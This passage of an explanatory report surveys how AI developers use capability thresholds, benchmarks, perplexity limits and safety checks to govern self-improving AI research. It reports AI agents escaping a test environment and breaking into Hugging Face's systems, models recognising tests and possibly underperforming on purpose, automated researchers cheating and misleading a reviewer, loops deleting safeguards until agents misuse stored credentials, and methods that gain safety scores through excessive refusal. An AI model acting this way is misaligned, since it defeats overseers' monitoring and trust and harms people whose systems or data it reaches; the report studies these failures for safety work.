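In the experiments with changed rules, the new tests arrived with the new rule. An operator might learn of such a change only after an incident, and until then nothing would trigger a retest. The study also assumes that the tests are correct. A loop with faulty tests could roll back from a safe program to an unsafe one.

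The programs were small and did a single job, so researchers could run hundreds of histories and compare them fairly. The other studies used short series of tasks or artificial games, and in several of them the researchers deliberately supplied the bad experience. None of them sampled agents in ordinary use, so their failure rates do not estimate how often deployed agents become unsafe.

In the permission experiments, neither the language model that wrote the edits nor the editing procedure changed. SkillMisevo-Bench kept its language model fixed too. The results therefore do not cover a system that also rewrites its own editing procedure, a case that Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

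## How AI developers use capability scores in safety decisions

The companies that build the most capable language models increasingly use them to develop the next ones, so they face much the same question as the operator of a self-improvement loop. The operator treats a high capability score as a reason to keep a change, but the companies' safety assessments mostly treat a high score on a test of a dangerous ability as a reason to add safeguards, and a low score as a reason to think that the model cannot do much harm.

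### A low score as evidence of safety

One argument that a model is safe is that it is not capable of causing harm. Developers like this inability argument because it does not require them to know the model's inclinations, which are much harder to measure than its abilities.

In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the developer xAI used the model's limited capability in cyberattacks as evidence of safety. The company acknowledged that Grok 4 knew far more about hacking than earlier models, but cited outside tests in which its ability to carry out a complete cyberattack was "below the level of a human professional". In biology, Grok 4 did significantly better than human experts, so xAI could not make the same argument, and only safeguards could support a claim of safety.

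As in a self-improvement loop, a safety argument based on capability scores may no longer hold for the next version, and a model that gets better at AI research also shortens the time until that version arrives.

### What counts as dangerous self-improvement

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that sets capability thresholds for AI research and lists what the company will do when a model reaches one.

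| Company and level | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, with automation as a substantial cause | Closer monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment assessments, reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
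| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automatic, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
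| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stricter security |

(The OpenAI rows follow its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind rows follow its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.)

Google says in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* that acceleration and automation would probably appear together, but that either alone could increase some risks, including progress too fast for human oversight to keep up with.

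The thresholds differ. If AI doubled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but remain far from the speed condition in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind does not give a number. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's condition in more detail. A doubling means as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring, and Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

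An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors went ahead. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that the new policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals and outside review of the company's risk reports. One goal was to develop an automated method that could find jailbreaks as well as everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October 2026.

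### Saturation and contamination

To apply a threshold, a developer has to measure a model's capabilities, and the usual benchmarks no longer do this well. Many are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the results hardly distinguish them. MMLU, a large set of exam questions, reached this point in about five years. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

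GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is also nearly saturated. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* reports that experts score about 65% in their own fields, while all the leading models score between 91% and 95%. With only 198 questions, a score near 93% has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone, so even the top and bottom of that range are hard to tell apart. A developer can tell from such a score that a model has passed a certain level, but not how far beyond that level it is.

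Harder tests help only if they contain enough hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long skilled people need to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. A model that could handle tasks twice as long would still score well inside that range.

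Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model may remember a solution instead of working it out. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks, is vulnerable because the original solutions are public. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the tasks. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject some correct solutions.

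Even so, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Mentat. That leaves about 30 failures, so the model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have worked out or remembered what the tests required, and the score cannot show which. SWE-bench Verified is therefore no longer good evidence of differences between leading models, although a very low score would still be informative.

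One remedy for contamination is to keep test tasks secret. In late 2026, the organisation behind the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, rebuilt it with a large share of secret tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. Developers may have tuned those models to the public tasks, but the new tasks are also deliberately ambiguous, so the drop can't be attributed to contamination alone.

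### Weak elicitation and test recognition

A test can also miss an ability that a model has. Developers try to avoid this through elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made a piece of code run 427 times as fast as the original when it worked in a new harness. This was more than twice the speedup it achieved in the company's standard setup, and above the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic considered equal to 40 hours of expert work. Someone who tested the model only in the standard setup would have concluded that it was below that level.

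Outside testers often have less to work with than the developer. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release in 2024, says that the UK's AI Safety Institute probably had only shallow access to the model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Users have much more time than outside testers and can apply techniques invented after the release, so they may bring out abilities that the testers missed.

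Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Google's safety report on the model of that name. He finds that such recognition is "much higher" than before, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. In one case, Argon reasoned that it must not tamper with a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model behaved well, but its stated reason might not apply if it thought nobody was studying it.

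These faults bias the inability argument in different directions. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a developer who relies on the score will add safeguards too early. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so the developer will add them too late. Deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises a test would have the same effect. Developers can't assume that these errors cancel out, because nobody knows how large any of them is for a given model.

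### From tests to staff surveys and trend lines

By early 2026, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out dangerous research ability. Anthropic wrote in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of these tests and that the company would probably discontinue them. It based its assessment mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

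People who work with a model every day notice things that a benchmark misses. But even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could plausibly have disagreed. The employees also share an employer and much of their experience, so they could easily all be wrong in the same way.

Later in 2026, Anthropic began to measure its pace of progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on a common scale. In a simple version,

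expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 3 units above that difficulty scores 95%, and one 4 units above scores 98%. The fourth unit adds only 3 percentage points on this benchmark, but it would make a clear difference to the score on a harder one. The method can therefore track progress over a long period, even though each benchmark saturates and no model has been tested on all of them. According to notes by the data scientist Hugo Bowne-Anderson, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its numbers are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's.

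On this index, Anthropic's best models improved by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equal to about five months of progress at that rate, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above it. To estimate the acceleration, Anthropic divides the recent slope by the earlier one, so a doubling of the rate would mean about 27 points a year.

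In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that including recent models used only inside the company raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a trend based on released models alone would have understated it.

A ratio of slopes may also be meaningless. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are. If a point near the top of an index represents less real progress than a point near the bottom, steady progress will look like acceleration. Item response theory gives the scale regular units, but only by assuming a particular curve relating ability to score.

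Even a real acceleration can have causes other than AI. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of Epoch AI's public index almost doubled from April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for solving tasks. To account for other causes, Anthropic's policy requires that automation plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Deciding whether it is requires judgment, because no capability index can show this.

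### How Anthropic met its threshold

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. According to Zinner, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR then did its own study with deep access to the company. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. That range is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice.

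On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card covered only one model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

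Anthropic had a good reason to act on expectations, because its evidence comes largely from what it calls "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores start to rise faster only after the research behind the new models is finished, and the company admits that it has recognised an acceleration only afterwards. Acting on a forecast avoids this delay. But METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted from the public assessment, so outsiders cannot check the basis for the decision.

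### Google DeepMind's index

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about its own work in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the company's AI research process as a whole has not sped up significantly, and that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that an internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The monthly gain was about 30% larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more investment and computing power rather than to AI speeding up research.

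A result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the pace stayed the same. About half a year of data contains few new models, so a real increase of 30% could easily fail to reach significance. The index also cannot separate the effect of more computing power from that of AI assistance, so Google DeepMind relied on other evidence as well. It surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and examined how work was divided between people and AI. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, and the share of code changes that an agent handled completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. About 88% of changes still needed human edits, and people remained central to choosing directions and designing experiments.

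These figures fit the conclusion that the risk is low for now, though they also allow a different emphasis. In the same week, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto a path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. Some Google employees doubted that Argon's scores matched its real abilities, especially in programming, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. If the employees are right, an index made of such tests could rise without a matching rise in ability.

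### What developers do not report

Comparing the companies is difficult because they choose their own measures. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. It concludes that it is unclear how much AI is accelerating its own development. Several developers say AI writes most of their new code, but no system they have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

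Anthropic has published some of the missing figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work and takes some part in more than 90%. In one week of July 2026, 6% of the computing power for this research went to safety. The company's monitoring systems blocked an agent about once in 47,000 decisions, which could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss much of their misbehavior.

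Developers themselves report both their models' capability scores and what they do in response. In late November, Anthropic announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The critical blog Tech Trenches objects in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety and that nobody outside the company can verify the wait.

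### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that every developer already tracks in some form. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The measure uses only the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* tokens that really came next:

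log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a passage. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and pretraining loss is its value after the first stage of training, in which the model learns only to predict text.

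On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model. Small changes in perplexity can evidently accompany very large changes in capability.

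Pachocki argues that perplexity will stay informative when benchmarks go out of date. Most modern tests would reveal nothing about GPT-2, and GPT-4 largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time, but both models predict text. He also thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that nobody could have predicted which ones would appear at which level. A limit based on perplexity would therefore cover dangers that nobody has written a test for, and it would apply however much of the research AI had done. This matters to him because he thinks an avalanche of AI-assisted pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring research could keep up.

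OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Exame notes in *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) that this range is an extrapolation, not a proposed ceiling.

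In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, because people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the criteria for the first should focus on whether people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman argue that the standards have to be shared so that a cautious company does not fall behind. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and propose using it alongside other evaluations.

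Pachocki had not specified the plan's milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, and a model's score depends on the text used and how the developer divides it into tokens.

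### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss does not register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models:

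| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, although the 22 points between them correspond to more than a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* from the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

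Kaplan's second point is an application of Goodhart's law. A developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit therefore gives developers a reason to lower the score, whereas selection in a self-improvement loop raises it. A company has the same incentive whenever it benefits from a finding that its model is too weak to be dangerous.

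Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A model that earns rewards for exploiting a faulty environment may learn to pursue high scores in other settings.

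Anthropic's automated tests lend some support to the view that larger pretrained models are not in themselves the problem. Its misalignment score, where lower is better, fell as pretraining size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that this trend is hard to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of tests. Results at OpenAI suggest the opposite. In September the company decided not to release a successor to its Astra model because it had done worse on safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame.

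The first objection rules out pretraining loss as the only limit, but Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and wants other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several, adding benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He also suggests outside auditors inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. The second objection is more serious, because even a combination of measures works only if developers cannot easily falsify any of them.

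Limits based on computing power, an older measure, can miss the systems they are meant to cover. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a common regulatory threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that reliance on this threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face outside regulation, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In that incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part.

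### Thresholds as triggers

People can defend capability thresholds as a way to decide when more safeguards are due, without claiming that a score shows a system is safe. A company that waits for proof of danger will probably act too late, and one that demands every possible safeguard from the start will spend much of its effort on models that do not need them. Agreeing on a threshold in advance also makes it harder to lower the standard once a profitable model is ready.

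Even a crude measure can be good enough for a safety decision if the developer decides beforehand how to treat uncertainty. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3. A company that adds safeguards only when the whole range is above 2 would not add them yet, while one that adds them as soon as 2 is plausible would already have done so. Neither would need a more precise estimate to decide, but the second would have its safeguards in place earlier, at the risk of adding them unnecessarily.

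The defence works less well for systems below the threshold. If a developer adds no further safeguards until a model reaches the threshold, the decision to proceed before then still rests on the inability argument and the weak tests behind it. Above the threshold, the developer needs separate evidence that the safeguards work, because a capability score cannot show this. The trigger's usefulness also depends on how the developer responds to it. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

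## Safety measures proposed in place of benchmark scores

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but the threshold doesn't show whether a particular change in a self-improvement loop is safe to keep. Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence for that decision, from separate safety tests to mathematical proofs. Most of them could become optimization targets once a loop uses them to select changes, so they need the same scrutiny as the benchmark score.

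### A safety condition or a weighted total

One way to make a loop consider safety is to add a safety score to the benchmark score, for example:

total = 0.8 × tasks solved + 0.2 × safety tests passed

| | Tasks solved | Safety tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 50% | 99% | 59.8 |
| Variant | 60% | 79% | 63.8 |

The variant wins, although it fails 21 times as many safety tests as the incumbent. In this total, one extra point of task success offsets a loss of four points of safety. With equal weights, this variant would lose, but one with the same safety record that solved 71% of the tasks would win. Any choice of weights sets how much extra capability can offset a given loss of safety.

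A separate safety requirement prevents a high score from making up for failed safety tests. If a variant must pass at least 98% of the safety tests whatever its score, this one fails. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends building security checks into selection in this way, as engineers do with constraints in evolutionary optimisation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise separates the estimate of a change's usefulness from the evidence needed to approve it. In *ETA* (2026), which describes an agent for robots, an update must pass all four checks, and the agent cannot rewrite its safety rules. *SAHOO* (2026) goes further and halts the whole improvement process if one cycle violates several critical constraints.

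An agent could pass many safety tests by refusing to do anything, so it should also have to meet a minimum standard of usefulness. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) searches for the harness with the lowest security risk among those that meet set requirements for usefulness.

Weighted penalties sometimes work. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) studied models that improved through further training. Without protection, the safety score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fell from 99.04% to 69.85% as its capability rose. Penalising unsafe answers only slowed the decline. Penalising changes to the internal features that make the model refuse harmful requests kept the safety score above 95%, with equally large capability gains. However, this second penalty protects only the model's refusals, and a model might become unsafe in other ways while those features stayed the same.

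### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

An agent can meet a safety condition at every step and still lose its backup safeguards. Engineers often use overlapping safeguards so that one still works if another fails. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) shows how a self-improvement loop can delete such safeguards without failing a safety test.

In the main experiment, an agent's notes contained another user's working login details, and four written safeguards discouraged the agent from using them. For the model in the loop, either of two of these safeguards was enough on its own to prevent the misuse. When an edit deleted one of the two, the other still worked, so a safety test showed almost nothing wrong.

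In each round, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard and used different acceptance tests to decide whether to allow the deletion. They then replaced the agent's model with a weaker one, Qwen3-30B, and counted how often the final agents misused the login details.

| Acceptance test | Loops that ended unsafe | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 48% |
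| More tasks solved, and little harm in 120 safety runs | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, and still safe without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Statistically significant gain in tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The ordinary safety test kept every agent safe under the original model, but a single deletion would have made five of the six unsafe. The weaker model relied mainly on the safeguard that labelled each note with its owner, and some loops had deleted that safeguard.

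The good result in the last row depends on the safeguards reducing task success only slightly. The significance test accepted only 4% of the proposed deletions because they brought hardly any real gain. In a second setting, the agent had to ask an owner before deleting something, which lowered its task success by about 15 percentage points. This safeguard's protection survived in all six loops when the significance test used batches of 20 tasks. It was lost in all six with batches of 40, because the larger samples made the test more reliable at detecting the gain from dropping the safeguard.

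One remedy is to prevent the loop from editing safety rules. When the researchers froze only the essential rule in a setting where safeguards reduced task success, all six agents stayed safe and task success fell by 5 points. Requiring agents to stay safe after any one safeguard was removed also worked there, but lowered task success by 35 points. Freezing the text is not enough by itself. In a test of an existing optimiser, GEPA, all the credential rules survived word for word, but two of the three final agents had a new instruction to log in with the stored credentials, and both misused them when run on the weaker model.

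The researchers planted deletions in most of these loops, so the results do not show how often safeguards erode in ordinary use. With two stronger replacement models, the agents from looser tests misused the details only 2.5 percentage points more often than those from the significance test. But an operator who changes the model has reason to test the whole agent again.

### Safety benchmarks as the target

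Developers can also use a self-improvement loop to try to raise safety, not just to keep it from declining. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic fellowship study from August 2026, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, called automated alignment researchers, searched for training methods that improve scores on safety benchmarks. The agents retrained small open models rather than themselves, but selection worked much as it does in such a loop.

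Five agents worked in parallel on one alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research and the others' results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour. Approved code then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator scored the trained model.

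The study used three to five safety benchmarks as the target for each failure. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Another safety benchmark was hidden from them entirely. Three capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, could disqualify a method but not raise its score.

For each target benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

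share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. Shares of 90%, 90% and 0% have an ordinary average of 60%, but their geometric mean is zero. If the last share were 10%, the geometric mean would be 43%, so strong results can still partly hide a weak one.

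| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool results | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
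| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the method with the highest target score also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The hidden benchmarks used new subjects, scenarios or formats, but they tested the same mechanism as the targets. A method that stops a model from lying under pressure, for example, might not stop a model from lying when told to.

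Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another independent test. They used Petri, in which an AI auditor invents situations and converses with the model. An AI judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The selected methods did better than the original model for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

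Higher target scores did not always mean safer audit results. For deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method cut the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner cut it to 2.1. Safety may have levelled off because the models had learned all they could from the target benchmarks, or because such small models were close to their limits. It may also have kept improving too slowly for the study to detect.

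### What the automated researchers could have missed

The results depended heavily on the choice of target benchmarks. When one team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, it closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. Someone who checked only the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised. In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, the winners from optimising three benchmarks individually showed almost no average improvement on the benchmarks not used to optimise them.

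Some methods in the jailbreak experiment raised the safety score by making the model refuse too often. In one case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, below the required 58%. A separate test for excessive refusal rejected such methods. On one of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the safety gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed, so selecting on the safety score alone would have favoured the rejected methods.

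The capability check in the main experiment was weak. It rejected a method only when the decline was too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error, which usually meant a drop of more than 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of the cases. Ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be chance, though they do not prove a loss of capability in each case. Such losses could add up in a self-improvement loop.

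A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well. No final result came from cheating. The true number of cheating attempts may be higher, because the monitor could miss a successful deception. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

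The agents found better methods than the 28 experienced human researchers in the study, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap in Petri scores, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the aim was to improve scores on these audits, they no longer provided an independent test.

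Safety benchmarks can therefore be useful targets when there are several of them and other tests stay hidden. But agents cannot optimise a benchmark for a failure that nobody has recognised. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive training on other tasks, which a self-improving system would undergo.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

The automated researchers could not change their evaluator, but many coding agents write their own tests, and a self-improvement loop could use the results to decide whether to keep a change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach by having language models write programs that play Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, a model could revise both the program and its tests. The researchers separately measured the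 program's real performance under slightly different game conditions.

Seven models each wrote programs to play five games, without any protection. All 35 final programs scored at least 70% on the model's own tests, but 15 of them scored below the reference score for random play. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests for all five games, but its Pong program got the lowest possible score in the game itself.

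This could happen without the agents cheating. If an agent misunderstands how a game works, its program and its tests can share the mistake. Agents also found good strategies and later replaced them with worse ones that still passed the tests.

Guo and colleagues give a simple limit on what an agent's own evidence can achieve:

rate of wrong rejections + rate of wrong acceptances ≥ 1 − D

Here *D* measures how different the evidence looks for good and bad changes, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Suppose good changes pass the agent's tests 95% of the time and bad ones 90%, and the agent has no other evidence. Then *D* is 0.05, and the two error rates add up to at least 95%. Better tests or outside evidence could bring the total below 95%, but using the same tests more cleverly could not.

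Their remedy, SEAL, adds a small hidden test outside the agent's control. It rejects any program that does clearly worse than the current one and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the agent, much like REUSE. Each of six models playing Breakout ended with a higher average score with SEAL than without protection. With Gemini-3-Flash, the score rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference of 30.5. When the researchers also revealed the hidden test's scores to the agent, five models did worse and the sixth did the same.

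The outside test may account for only part of the improvement. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A loop that used the agent's own tests but kept the existing program after a rejection reached 13.9, so keeping a good program made a larger difference than the source of the test. SEAL also still relies on a proxy. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the hidden test's score from 12.7 to 14.2 while real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

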